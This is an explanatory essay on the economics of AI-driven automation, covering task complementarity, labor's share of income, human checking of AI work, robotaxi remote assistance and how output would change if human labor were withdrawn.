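Jones and Tonetti also modeled what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. By 2023, capital's share of income in private business would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. For computers and electronics, they froze the set of automated tasks in 1987, and capital's share in 2017 would have been at most 3 percent instead of 46 percent. These model results show how strong the Baumol effect would be on its own. In the model, capital kept its share only because machines kept taking over new tasks. Freezing automation in 1950 would also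 have eliminated at least 87 percent of the productivity growth that followed.

Something similar happened between industries. IEA (2025), slides for a lecture at the International Economic Association, shows that labor's share fell sharply in US manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade between 1980 and 2020. It fell less in the economy as a whole because labor-intensive industries came to make up more of it. Restrepo also finds the decline concentrated in sectors such as manufacturing and retail, and concludes from a survey of the research that automation displaces workers from tasks as these models assume.

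Automation is only one possible reason for the drop in labor's share after 2000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, list others that economists have proposed, including globalization, weaker unions, an aging population and the growing dominance of large firms. They also find that labor's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021 in eleven other industrialized countries, which surely automated too.

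### Are the tasks really complements?

Everything so far depends on σ being below 1. At σ = 1, labor's share in the example stays at 10 percent however many machines there are, and above 1 it falls as machines accumulate.

Economists have rarely measured σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They have mostly estimated the elasticity between all capital and all labor, which Jones and Tonetti argue is an upper limit on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms can use more of what the machines already produce, and they can also move tasks from people to machines. The capital–labor elasticity reflects both responses, while σ reflects only the first. So if the capital–labor elasticity is below 1, σ should be too.

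Estimates of the elasticity vary a lot. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for publication bias and two methodological problems. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. Autor and Kausik estimate 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other eleven countries together. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.1. Both rely on an approximation that works well only when the elasticity is close to 1, so they are weak evidence against a much lower value. Autor and Kausik note that many published estimates lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so some economists would dispute that the elasticity is even below 1.

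The exact value of σ matters almost as much as whether it is above or below 1. This table repeats the earlier example, with 90 percent of tasks automated, for several values of σ.

| σ | Labor's share at K/L = 9 | At K/L = 81 | At K/L = 729 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.72 | 10% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.92 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.92, the Baumol effect is barely visible. But output without people is still zero in every cell of the table, because every task is essential.

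Jones and Tonetti also draw evidence from computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, firms should have responded to its falling price by using so much more of it that its share of income grew. Computers' share did rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since dropped to 3.0 percent. Computers also took over new tasks in those years, which alone should have raised their share, so the fall is quite good evidence that σ is below 1.

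That series comes from figures published in December 2024, so it misses the AI data centers built since then. If the share has gone back up, σ could still be low, because computers could have taken over many new tasks at once. Without a reliable count of tasks, we can't tell from one input's share of income whether the rise came from newly automated tasks or a high σ.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test. If AI takes over some of those decisions, β goes up but σ doesn't change.

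Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a third of the economy, or about half of what workers earn. With σ at 0.3, total output would rise by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it would rise by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple. In each case, all income would go to whoever did the other tasks. At σ = 1 or above, output would be infinite, which Jones and Tonetti consider a reason to think σ is below 1. Their argument works for tasks like growing food, since it seems absurd that unlimited software could make up for having no food, but it works much less well for something like the decorative finish in the ten-task example. A single σ for the whole economy averages over both kinds of task.

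### How much depends on the task data

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of a language model to estimate automation the "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers would change. In that draft, machines' productivity grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people's in every sector. By March, the figure was 3.

If the true rate of automation was half the language model's estimate, people would have been doing about 36 percent of the tasks in 2023 rather than 19 percent. They would still have received 58 percent of the income, so their share of income would have been well above their share of tasks even with an error this large.

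Jones and Tonetti's explanation for the pattern is less certain. It requires machines to improve faster than people, so that the Baumol effect pushes labor's share up while automation pushes it down. With the halved rate, the minimum gap in productivity growth nearly vanishes in private business and falls below zero in software. The real gap could be much larger, but their method no longer shows that it is. Changing σ weakens the explanation less, since the minimum for private business stays between 2.2 and 6.2 points for values of σ from 0.1 to 0.5.

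New tasks could also explain a steady labor share. Aghion and colleagues discuss work by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. The fraction of all tasks that machines do then stays constant, and so can labor's share, without any Baumol effect. Jones and Tonetti's data can't rule this out, because their lists include only tasks that already existed in 1950. Probably both happened, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

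Even perfect data on the average level of automation might not be enough to predict labor's share. In a model by the economist Martinez, labor's share falls when the most automated firms automate further, but rises when the least automated firms do. Two industries with the same automation share could then have different labor shares, depending on which firms automated.

### When automation outruns the Baumol effect

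The two-thirds result in Aghion and colleagues' simulation depends on how fast automation spreads. Restrepo worked out for them that, with the same model and σ, capital's share goes to 100 percent instead if machines take over a large enough fraction of the remaining tasks each year, relative to the rate of investment. Automation then raises β too quickly for the Baumol effect to offset it.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, reach the same end point with a model in which the speed of automation depends on data. Doing a task produces data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work, and machines get better at the task as the data accumulate. Doubling the data less than doubles a machine's productivity, but productivity has no upper limit.

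In such an economy, automation could not stop for good at 90 percent of tasks, or at any other share short of 100 percent. Machines would keep improving at the automated tasks, and the Baumol effect would make capital ever cheaper relative to wages. People would keep producing data as they did the remaining tasks, and machines would get better at those too. Eventually a machine would be the cheaper choice for one of them. If tasks are complements, capital's share tends to 100 percent and wages eventually stop growing.

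Here, complementarity has the opposite effect from the earlier examples. Farboodi and colleagues describe labor as training its own replacement. The economy can't do without the human tasks, so people keep doing a lot of them, and that work generates the data machines need to take them over.

The last tasks take a long time to automate. In the basic version of the model, where the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power of time. In the main illustration, automation slows noticeably after about 95 percent of tasks are automated. The remaining share eventually falls as one over the fourth root of time, so the total time elapsed must grow about sixteenfold for each halving.

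People keep those last tasks for a different reason than in Aghion and colleagues' model. Farboodi and colleagues stress that machines could do them, but at a higher cost than people. If everyone stopped working and the machines could switch tasks without help, output would fall, but not necessarily to zero.

The weak point in the argument for full automation is its assumption that machines can improve without limit at every task, given enough data. Farboodi and colleagues don't test this assumption against evidence. Rare tasks, such as restarting a power grid after a total blackout, may never generate much data, although the model lets machines learn from related tasks too. If machines reach a limit on even a few essential tasks, the argument fails.

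In Restrepo's model of an economy with artificial general intelligence, labor's share of income goes to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption, so that some essential physical tasks take enormous or even infinite computing power to automate. Labor's share then settles above zero as long as computing power is finite. The outcome in Jones and Tonetti's simulations also depends on whether machines can do the last tasks, with capital's share eventually going to 100 percent, to zero or to somewhere in between.

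Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that economists pay too much attention to σ, because σ stops mattering for labor once the scarce tasks are no longer human ones. Growth would then be limited by other things, such as energy. This seems right as a point about the theory, whether or not it happens around 2030, as the author forecasts. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones wrote that weak links "earn high returns" because they are scarce. The mathematics doesn't require a weak link to be a person. If electricity becomes the scarce input, its owners will receive the growing share.

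The remaining human tasks take a growing share of cost only if buyers can't do without them, machines get cheaper faster than they spread, and machines still can't do some tasks. The last condition can fail suddenly. In the earlier example with 729 machines per worker, labor's share was 90 percent. If those machines became able to do the last tenth of the tasks as well as people, each worker would add exactly as much output as one more machine. Labor's share would drop to about 0.1 percent, and machines alone could produce nearly all of the output, up from none.

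## Why a few remaining tasks can require many people

An industry in which machines do 99 percent of the tasks may still need more than 1 percent of its former workforce. People may spend far longer on the remaining tasks than they used to, because the value of everything else depends on doing them well. Those tasks may also come up in thousands of places at unpredictable times, or require years of experience.

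### When quality multiplies

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production as a set of tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the product. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. In simplified form, expected output is

Y = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

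where B is the value of the output if nothing goes wrong and each q is the chance of getting one task right. With a hundred tasks and a 99 percent chance of success at each, expected output is only 37 percent of B.

Suppose machines do 99 of the 100 tasks perfectly, and a person succeeds at the last one 90 percent of the time. Raising that rate to 99 percent would raise total output by a tenth. If B is $1 billion a year, that adds $90 million, so the firm can afford to spend a lot on that one task. In Kremer's model it would have to find a more skilled worker, because he assumes that several less skilled people can't replace one highly skilled one. Real firms can also pay extra people to check the work.

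Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the same idea to a worker with a fixed number of hours. The more time the worker spends on a task, the better the result, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker does the others better. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the algebra. A worker who splits h hours evenly among n tasks does each at quality a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k tasks and do them at quality θ, output becomes

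Y = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k).

A worker with ten tasks, ten hours and a = 1 initially spends one hour on each task. Each task has quality 1, so output is 1. Machines then take over nine tasks at quality 1, and the worker spends all ten hours on the tenth, raising both its quality and total output to 10. The automation share is 90 percent, but the worker's hours haven't changed. Output would still rise if the machines were somewhat worse than the worker, as long as their quality, θ, was above 0.77.

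Spending ten times as long on a task rarely makes the result ten times better. If quality grew only with the square root of the hours, output would rise to 3.2 instead of 10. The example also doesn't show that the firm needs all ten hours, because one hour on the tenth task would keep output at its original level of 1. The benefit of extra time explains why a firm might keep using people, but the firm needs them only because the tenth task is essential.

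Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks are complements, because the scores add up the risk to each task separately. How many jobs survive also depends on demand. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day and then become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that if machines do 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans responds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might use the time to serve clients better, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers.

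A large workforce on the last few tasks could also disappear quickly. Imas points out that a firm has much more reason to spend, say, $10 million on automating a task when it is the only human task left in a job, because the firm can then save the whole salary. One reader concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

The list of remaining tasks can also leave out work that people need to do to stay good at those tasks. In *Workflows and Automation*, workers keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks that machines can't do. If a firm automated everything it could, its workers might get worse at the remaining tasks.

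### Checking what AI has done

A lot of the human work that remains alongside AI consists of checking its output. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or can prompt an AI and check the result. If AI does several neighboring steps in a row, which they call a chain, the person checks only the last one. When any step in the chain fails, the AI has to redo the whole chain and the person has to check it again. The expected human time for a chain is therefore

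time for one prompt and check of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is the AI's chance of success at one step. Their example has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is handled separately, steps 1 and 2 take less time by hand and step 3 takes less time with AI, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes 15.6. The AI gets through the chain about once in four attempts, but each check takes just 4 units. Giving the AI step 2 makes sense even though it usually fails at it, because a person doing that step would break the chain and have to handle the time-consuming first step separately. AI carries out every step in the chain, but the person still works 40 percent as long as doing everything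 by hand would take.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, two of the four steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, using AI saves no time, and a person spends 28 units of time. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI does both. That is half the steps, but human time falls by only 13 percent, to 24.2 units. In an earlier draft, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples as one block of preparation, whereas a tutor does similar work in small pieces between a student's questions.

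To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's task lists with records of what people use Anthropic's models for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model to supply it. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, they found that AI was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after it. They also studied a set of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In those processes, AI did less of the work when the steps suited to it were more scattered, but they couldn't detect this effect in the O\*NET data. They stress that these associations don't prove cause. The average chain in the O\*NET data was only 1.45 steps long, so for now most AI steps stand alone and still need their own check.

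The model may understate the work of checking, because in it, a person notices every failure and a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. It also implies that human work can disappear several checks at a time. Once AI becomes reliable enough at one awkward step, that step and the ones on either side can form a single chain that needs only one check.

### People in particular places

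Cotra and Lee debated how many people a mostly automated AI civilization would need. Cotra suggested it might have millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee thought it would need far more people, citing mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but a person would have to be there for the other 1 percent. If the economy needs a resource from a particular mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

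In a factory trial reported in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a robot soldered motor cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes. Over 324 operations, fixing its failures took 94 seconds of human work, or about 0.5 percent of the time. If a worker is already busy at the next machine, these fixes add almost no labor. But if the robot is alone in a remote building, either someone waits there for five hours or production stops when it fails until someone arrives.

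If 10,000 sites run around the clock and each needs a person for 1 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year, the work totals 876,000 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so about 490 people could do it, provided they could move instantly between sites and were never idle. If someone must always be present at every site, the total is 87.6 million hours, which takes about 49,000 people.

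| Arrangement | People on duty at once | Full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| One pool for all sites, nobody ever idle | 100 | 490 |
| One pool, with spare staff for busy moments | 130 | 630 |
| One person for every ten neighboring sites | 1,000 | 4,900 |
| One person at every site | 10,000 | 49,000 |

In every row, machines run the sites without help 99 percent of the time, and the sites depend equally on people. If each site needs one hour of help in every hundred and can't continue without it, all 10,000 will stop within about four days of the people leaving, whether there were 490 or 49,000 of them.

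The second row assumes that problems at different sites are unrelated. On average 100 sites need help at any moment, and chance alone will rarely push that number above 130. But if a storm or a faulty software update stopped a tenth of the sites at once, 1,000 would need help and 870 of them would have to wait. Staffing for such a day could take several times as many people as the average workload suggests, most of whom would usually have nothing to do.

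### Knowledge that only experienced staff have

People can form a single pool only if they can do each other's work. If the problems at the 10,000 sites fall equally into ten specialties and nobody knows more than one, each specialty needs its own spare staff. Keeping delays about as rare as with a single pool then takes roughly 200 people on duty instead of 130.

To illustrate specialized knowledge, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a specific machine needs to avoid a specific problem. Economists and philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people haven't written down and perhaps couldn't.

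Cotra replies that by then the profit motive may already have led chipmakers to train AI to do the work. She adds that AI may also become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how strong the profit motive is. Replacing the staff would save their salaries, but he doubted it would make the factories run dramatically faster, and he expected that machines already do most of the routine work. Cotra answered that demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can expand, so the main gain would come from building more factories. Clara Collier, the interviewer, asked about the many suppliers upstream, where the incentive may be weaker. Cotra expected general-purpose robots, rather than systems trained separately for every job, to handle much of that work.

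Cotra's first reply is weaker for rare faults, which provide little training data or profit, so her argument there depends on her second reply. Trial and error might well succeed eventually, but the electricity supply and everything else the factory needs would have to keep working in the meantime. Lee's estimate of decades is also a guess, and it is about how quickly people could relearn the work. AI might learn it much faster.

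### Robotaxis and their remote helpers

Robotaxis are a good test of these ideas because machines do nearly all the driving while people help remotely. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents' combined time on duty averaged less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

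When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents, and an available agent offers advice that the car can reject. The agents don't steer or watch over particular cars. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. How often cars send requests is unknown. Markey's office wrote to seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, its report on the industry, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

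Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes about 300 employees, each working 40 hours a week. Waymo describes the agents as a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet. That staff also includes mechanics, electricians and depot workers.

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests arrived in what the company called a "concentrated spike." The people answering them fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

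In March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported on a city hearing about the outage. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 of its robotaxis had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. Emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that the stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo eventually suspended service.

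Waymo had enough agents for an ordinary day, but on December 20 hundreds of its cars ran into the same problem at once. The published figures still don't fully explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had produced requests, spread evenly over eleven hours, and each had taken an agent a full minute, eleven agents could have kept up. The requests must have been tightly bunched, taken much longer than usual, or gone to a small part of the pool. The last explanation is possible because Waymo sends each request only to agents certified for that type. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard if they help one car at a time.

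Some of this dependence resulted from Waymo's choice to introduce the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. After the outage, Waymo changed the software to give cars more information about power failures and let them proceed more decisively. If the change works, a similar outage would require fewer people, even though machines would do the same share of the driving.

The agents were still working during the outage, though they were slow to answer, so it doesn't show what would happen without them on an ordinary day. Both Waymo and Aurora, a driverless truck company, say that their vehicles can pull over safely if they can't reach anyone. A fleet could therefore be safe without remote staff and still lose much of its output, because a parked robotaxi provides no rides. Since the companies won't say how often a vehicle really needs an answer, nobody outside them can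 estimate how much output would be lost.

### A few people covering many tasks

Robotaxis also show how technology can reduce the number of people needed without automating more tasks. An ordinary taxi needs its own driver, but Waymo's agents help cars in several American cities from offices in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Remote work lets a shared pool of people do a job that used to require someone on the spot.

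Remote advice wasn't enough for every car, though, and people had to retrieve at least 63 robotaxis by hand during the outage. People at the hearing discussed having Waymo use companies like DoorDash, whose couriers are already spread around the city, to help with stalled cars. Such work requires someone nearby, though that person may not need much training.

If workers wore cameras and earpieces, as Cotra imagines, and an AI that knew all ten specialties told them what to do, any of them could respond to any problem, and the 10,000 sites would again need about 130 people on duty instead of 200. Lee still thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. The AI's instructions also wouldn't shorten the time it takes a worker to reach a site such as a mine in Chile.

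Installing a remotely operated robot at every site could cut the staff from 49,000 to about 630, while people still did the same 1 percent of the work. But the sites would stop within about four days if those 630 people left.

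## What labor's share of cost shows about dependence

Suppose each of those 10,000 sites costs $1 million a year to run, not counting wages, and each worker costs $100,000. Labor makes up about a third of total cost with a person at every site. Having 630 people work through remote robots instead cuts that share to 0.6 percent, not counting the cost of the robots, but the sites still can't run for long without people.

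Labor's share of cost measures one limited kind of dependence, the effect of losing a little labor. Suppose a company employs 100 people at $100,000 each and produces $100 million worth of goods a year. The company would hire another person if the last one hired added much more than $100,000 to output, and would let someone go if that person added much less. Losing one worker should therefore reduce output by about $100,000, or 0.1 percent, which is the 1 percent of labor lost multiplied by labor's 10 percent share. This calculation doesn't show how much output would fall if the company lost the other 99 workers too.

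### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that similar reasoning works for a whole economy. For labor, his theorem amounts to

percentage change in output ≈ labor's share of income × percentage change in labor.

When an industry's productivity changes, the percentage change in total output is the percentage change in productivity multiplied by the industry's sales divided by GDP. If an industry with sales of 4 percent of GDP becomes 1 percent less productive, total output falls by 0.04 percent. This holds however complicated the industry's supply chains are and however easily its customers could find a substitute.

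The theorem applies to an efficient economy, in which nobody could raise output by moving workers or materials from one use to another. It holds the supply of everything else fixed and is exact only for very small changes. The economist David Baqaee explains in an essay for EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* (2021) why the result doesn't depend on many details of the economy. If firms compete until prices equal marginal cost, their spending on an input shows how much output would change with slightly more or less of it. A small loss of the input causes people to move resources, but this barely affects total output because the resources were already in their best uses.

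Real economies meet these conditions only roughly. Baqaee reports that eliminating markups (the amounts by which prices exceed marginal cost) would have raised US productivity by about 20 percent in 2015. Markups can make labor's share of sales understate the effect of losing even a few workers. Suppose a company sells its product for twice what it costs to make, and wages are 10 percent of sales. Wages are then 20 percent of cost. If doubling all inputs would double output, losing 1 percent of the workers cuts output by about 0.2 percent, not the 0.1 percent that labor's share of sales implies.

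For the removal test, though, the main problem is the condition that changes be small, since removing everyone is the largest possible change.

### Why large losses are different

Walmart and the US electricity industry each have sales of about 4 percent of GDP. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017) points out that Hulten's theorem therefore gives them equal importance, although a large loss of electricity would surely do far more damage than a similar loss at Walmart.

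Shares of spending change as losses grow. If Walmart closed half its stores, shoppers would go elsewhere and Walmart's share of spending would shrink. If half the electricity supply disappeared, buyers would bid up the price of what was left, and electricity's share would rise sharply. Each further loss of electricity would then reduce output more than the last. Hulten's theorem still gives the effect of each small loss, but only when it uses the share at that point.

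Baqaee and Farhi approximate this by averaging the shares before and after a shock. Between 1972 and 1979, spending on crude oil rose from 1.8 to 7.6 percent of world GDP as producers restricted supply. They estimate that oil production ended up 13 percent below its trend. With the 1972 share, the loss is 1.8 percent of 13 percent, or 0.23 percent of world output. With the average share of 4.7 percent, it is 0.61 percent. In the version published in 2019, they describe this correction as almost tripling the estimate. Their January 2017 draft had much higher figures, 0.7 percent before the correction and 2.4 percent after it. The size of the oil shock is debatable, as they acknowledge, but the ratio between the corrected and uncorrected estimates doesn't depend on it.

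They also simulated shocks to individual US industries. Large losses in oil and gas did much more damage than equally large losses in retail, which has similar sales. Construction is a bigger industry than oil and gas, and small losses there did more damage, but very large losses did more damage in oil and gas. So ranking industries by their share of the economy can work for small disruptions but fail for catastrophic ones.

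Oil and gas matter so much in the simulation for two reasons. Nearly every industry uses them, so consumers can't avoid the shortage by buying different products. Moving workers and materials into oil and gas production also does little to raise output. Human labor seems to have both properties to an even greater degree, since every industry uses it and factories can't make more workers.

### Withdrawing labor step by step

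If σ is known, we can calculate the effect of withdrawing any amount of labor. In the formula for output with machines and people, Y^ρ is the sum of a capital term and a labor term, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Each term's fraction of the total is that input's share of income. If a fraction x of the workers leave, the labor term gets multiplied by (1 − x)^ρ and the capital term stays the same. Writing s_K and s_L for the original shares,

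new output ÷ old output = [s_K + s_L(1 − x)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Baqaee and Farhi prove that the same formula holds for an economy of many industries that buy from one another, as long as the elasticity of substitution is the same everywhere. Here is the loss of output when labor starts at 10 percent of cost.

| Labor withdrawn | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
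| 10% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 74% | 21% | 13% |
| 99% | 97% | 37% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

The top row illustrates Hulten's theorem, since losing 1 percent of labor reduces output by 0.1 percent whatever σ is. Even when 10 percent of labor is lost, the columns are hard to tell apart. In the bottom row, an economy with a 10 percent labor share could lose a fifth of its output or all of it, depending on σ.

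Changes in labor's share explain the difference. At σ = 0.3, labor's share rises from 10 to 36 percent when half the workers are gone, and to 96 percent when nine tenths are gone. At σ = 2, it falls to 7 percent and then to 3 percent, because machines replace the missing workers. At σ = 1, it stays at 10 percent throughout.

If labor starts with a smaller share of cost, losing some workers does less damage, but losing all of them does just as much. With labor at 1 percent of cost and σ at 0.3, losing half the workers reduces output by 1.7 percent, losing 90 percent of them reduces it by 39 percent, and losing all of them reduces it to zero.

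The share of tasks automated isn't in the formula and affects the result only through labor's share. Two economies with the same labor share and the same σ therefore lose the same fraction of output, even if machines do half the tasks in one and nearly all in the other.

With labor's share at 58 percent, as in US private business in 2023, and σ at 0.3, losing half the workers would cut output by 40 percent. That would be disastrous, but less severe than the collapse Restrepo expects if half of us stopped working. The formula assumes that the remaining workers can spread themselves across all the human tasks, which is optimistic because many jobs take years to learn. Baqaee and Farhi's main simulation fits short-run US data better when workers can't change industries. Industries' sales shares fluctuate from year to year by a weighted average of about 13 percent in the data, compared with 11.5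 percent in the simulation without movement and 6.9 percent with free movement.

The formula also assumes that the machines stay in working order and that the set of automated tasks is fixed. Without repairs, the losses would grow over time. If machines could take over some of the abandoned tasks, the losses would be smaller, possibly much smaller.

### Essential work can be cheap

Economists use water and diamonds to illustrate the difference between marginal and total value. People would die without water, but it is so plentiful in most places that one more liter is worth very little. Diamonds are scarce, so one more is worth a lot, though people can live without them. Prices, including wages, reflect marginal value.

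Suppose a town has 100 machines. Each needs one operator, and a machine with an operator produces $1,000 worth of goods a day. If 101 people want the work, one will be left out, and competition pushes wages down to the least that people will accept, say $50 a day. Labor's share is 5 percent. Now suppose two of them move away. That leaves 99 operators for 100 machines, and owners will bid wages up to nearly $1,000 to keep their machines running. Labor's share is close to 100 percent. Output has fallen by only 1 percent, and in both cases it would be zero if nobody came to work.

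This is the extreme case of σ = 0. Baqaee and Farhi note that Hulten's approximation is completely uninformative here, even for tiny changes. Few real workplaces are so rigid, but the example shows how labor's share could become very small in an economy that still needs people. If machines took over most tasks and the displaced workers crowded into the few that were left, wages there could fall sharply, and an observer who looked only at labor's share would think people had become unimportant.

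A high labor share can also overstate dependence. A plant might spend 60 percent of its $100 million budget on a dozen specialists with rare skills, yet need a minimum crew of only twelve. The warehouse with idle robots in its storeroom could manage without its workers even if it spent most of its money on wages.

A whole economy could also have a high labor share because people spend most of their income on human work that AI production doesn't need. Suppose machines produce all the food, power and chips so cheaply that most spending goes to live music, personal care and handmade furniture. If people stopped working, measured output would fall by more than half, but the AI production stack would keep running because it uses none of the missing goods and services. Labor's share of the stack's cost therefore matters more than its share of GDP for judging whether AI could run by itself, though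 even that share has the other problems.

### An economy that no longer needs workers

Restrepo describes the conditions under which such an economy might develop. His two main assumptions are that machines eventually become able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy can't grow without limit unless either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it also grows without limit. He calls all other work supplementary.

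Restrepo concludes that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even though the principle of comparative advantage might suggest that AI would specialize in some essential tasks and leave others to people. Under that principle, two trading countries gain from specializing even if one is better at everything. Restrepo reasons that computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. If people alone did an essential task, the economy would have more and more of everything else but a fixed amount of their work. Moving some computing power into that task would become increasingly valuable, so eventually somebody would do it.

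Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H) + N.

Q is now the economy's total computing power, and A is the output per unit of it. H is the computing power it would take to replace the people whose work competes directly with machines, and N is what other people add, mainly through supplementary work. The contributions of people and machines now add together, whereas before they multiplied each other.

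Suppose A is 1, Q is 900, H is 60 and N is 40. Output is 1,000 and labor's share is 10 percent. If everyone stopped working, output would fall to 900, a loss of 10 percent. In this economy, labor's share equals D, the fraction of output that depends on people. The withdrawal formula gives the same answer as σ becomes very large, since the loss approaches s_L × x. So labor's share measures dependence accurately when machines can replace people everywhere at a constant rate. But a 10 percent share is also compatible with a loss of 100 percent, and we can't tell from the share alone which economy we are in.

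If Q doubles in this example, output rises to 1,900 and labor's share falls to about 5 percent. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power, even if the population never changes. Wages don't fall to zero, because a person's work still saves computing power that someone could use elsewhere. But the cost of that computing power limits what the person can earn. As output keeps growing and wages stay within that limit, labor's share approaches zero.

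The end point may be far off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^27 operations per second, and the world's computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to reach that. AI might need much less computing power than a brain for most jobs, in which case labor's share would fall sooner. Restrepo also cites an estimate of 10^54 operations per second as a long-run possibility, which would make the human contribution negligible either way.

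### Replies to Restrepo

In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computers could replace athletes, since people watch sports partly because the competitors are human. But growth without human labor doesn't require machines that can do everything. They only need to do some set of tasks that would let output grow indefinitely even if all other work stayed fixed, which makes Restrepo's conclusion easier to reach. AI could run power stations, for example, even if people still wanted to watch humans play professional tennis.

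Restrepo assumes that doubling both labor and computing power doubles output. Thompson and colleagues also object that other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may be scarce, and that more work of any kind may not produce enough of them. To get Restrepo's results, AI would have to find substitutes for materials, space and energy as well as for people. This is a serious objection to unlimited growth but a much weaker one to independence from human labor, because an AI economy that stopped growing for lack of minerals would still not need workers.

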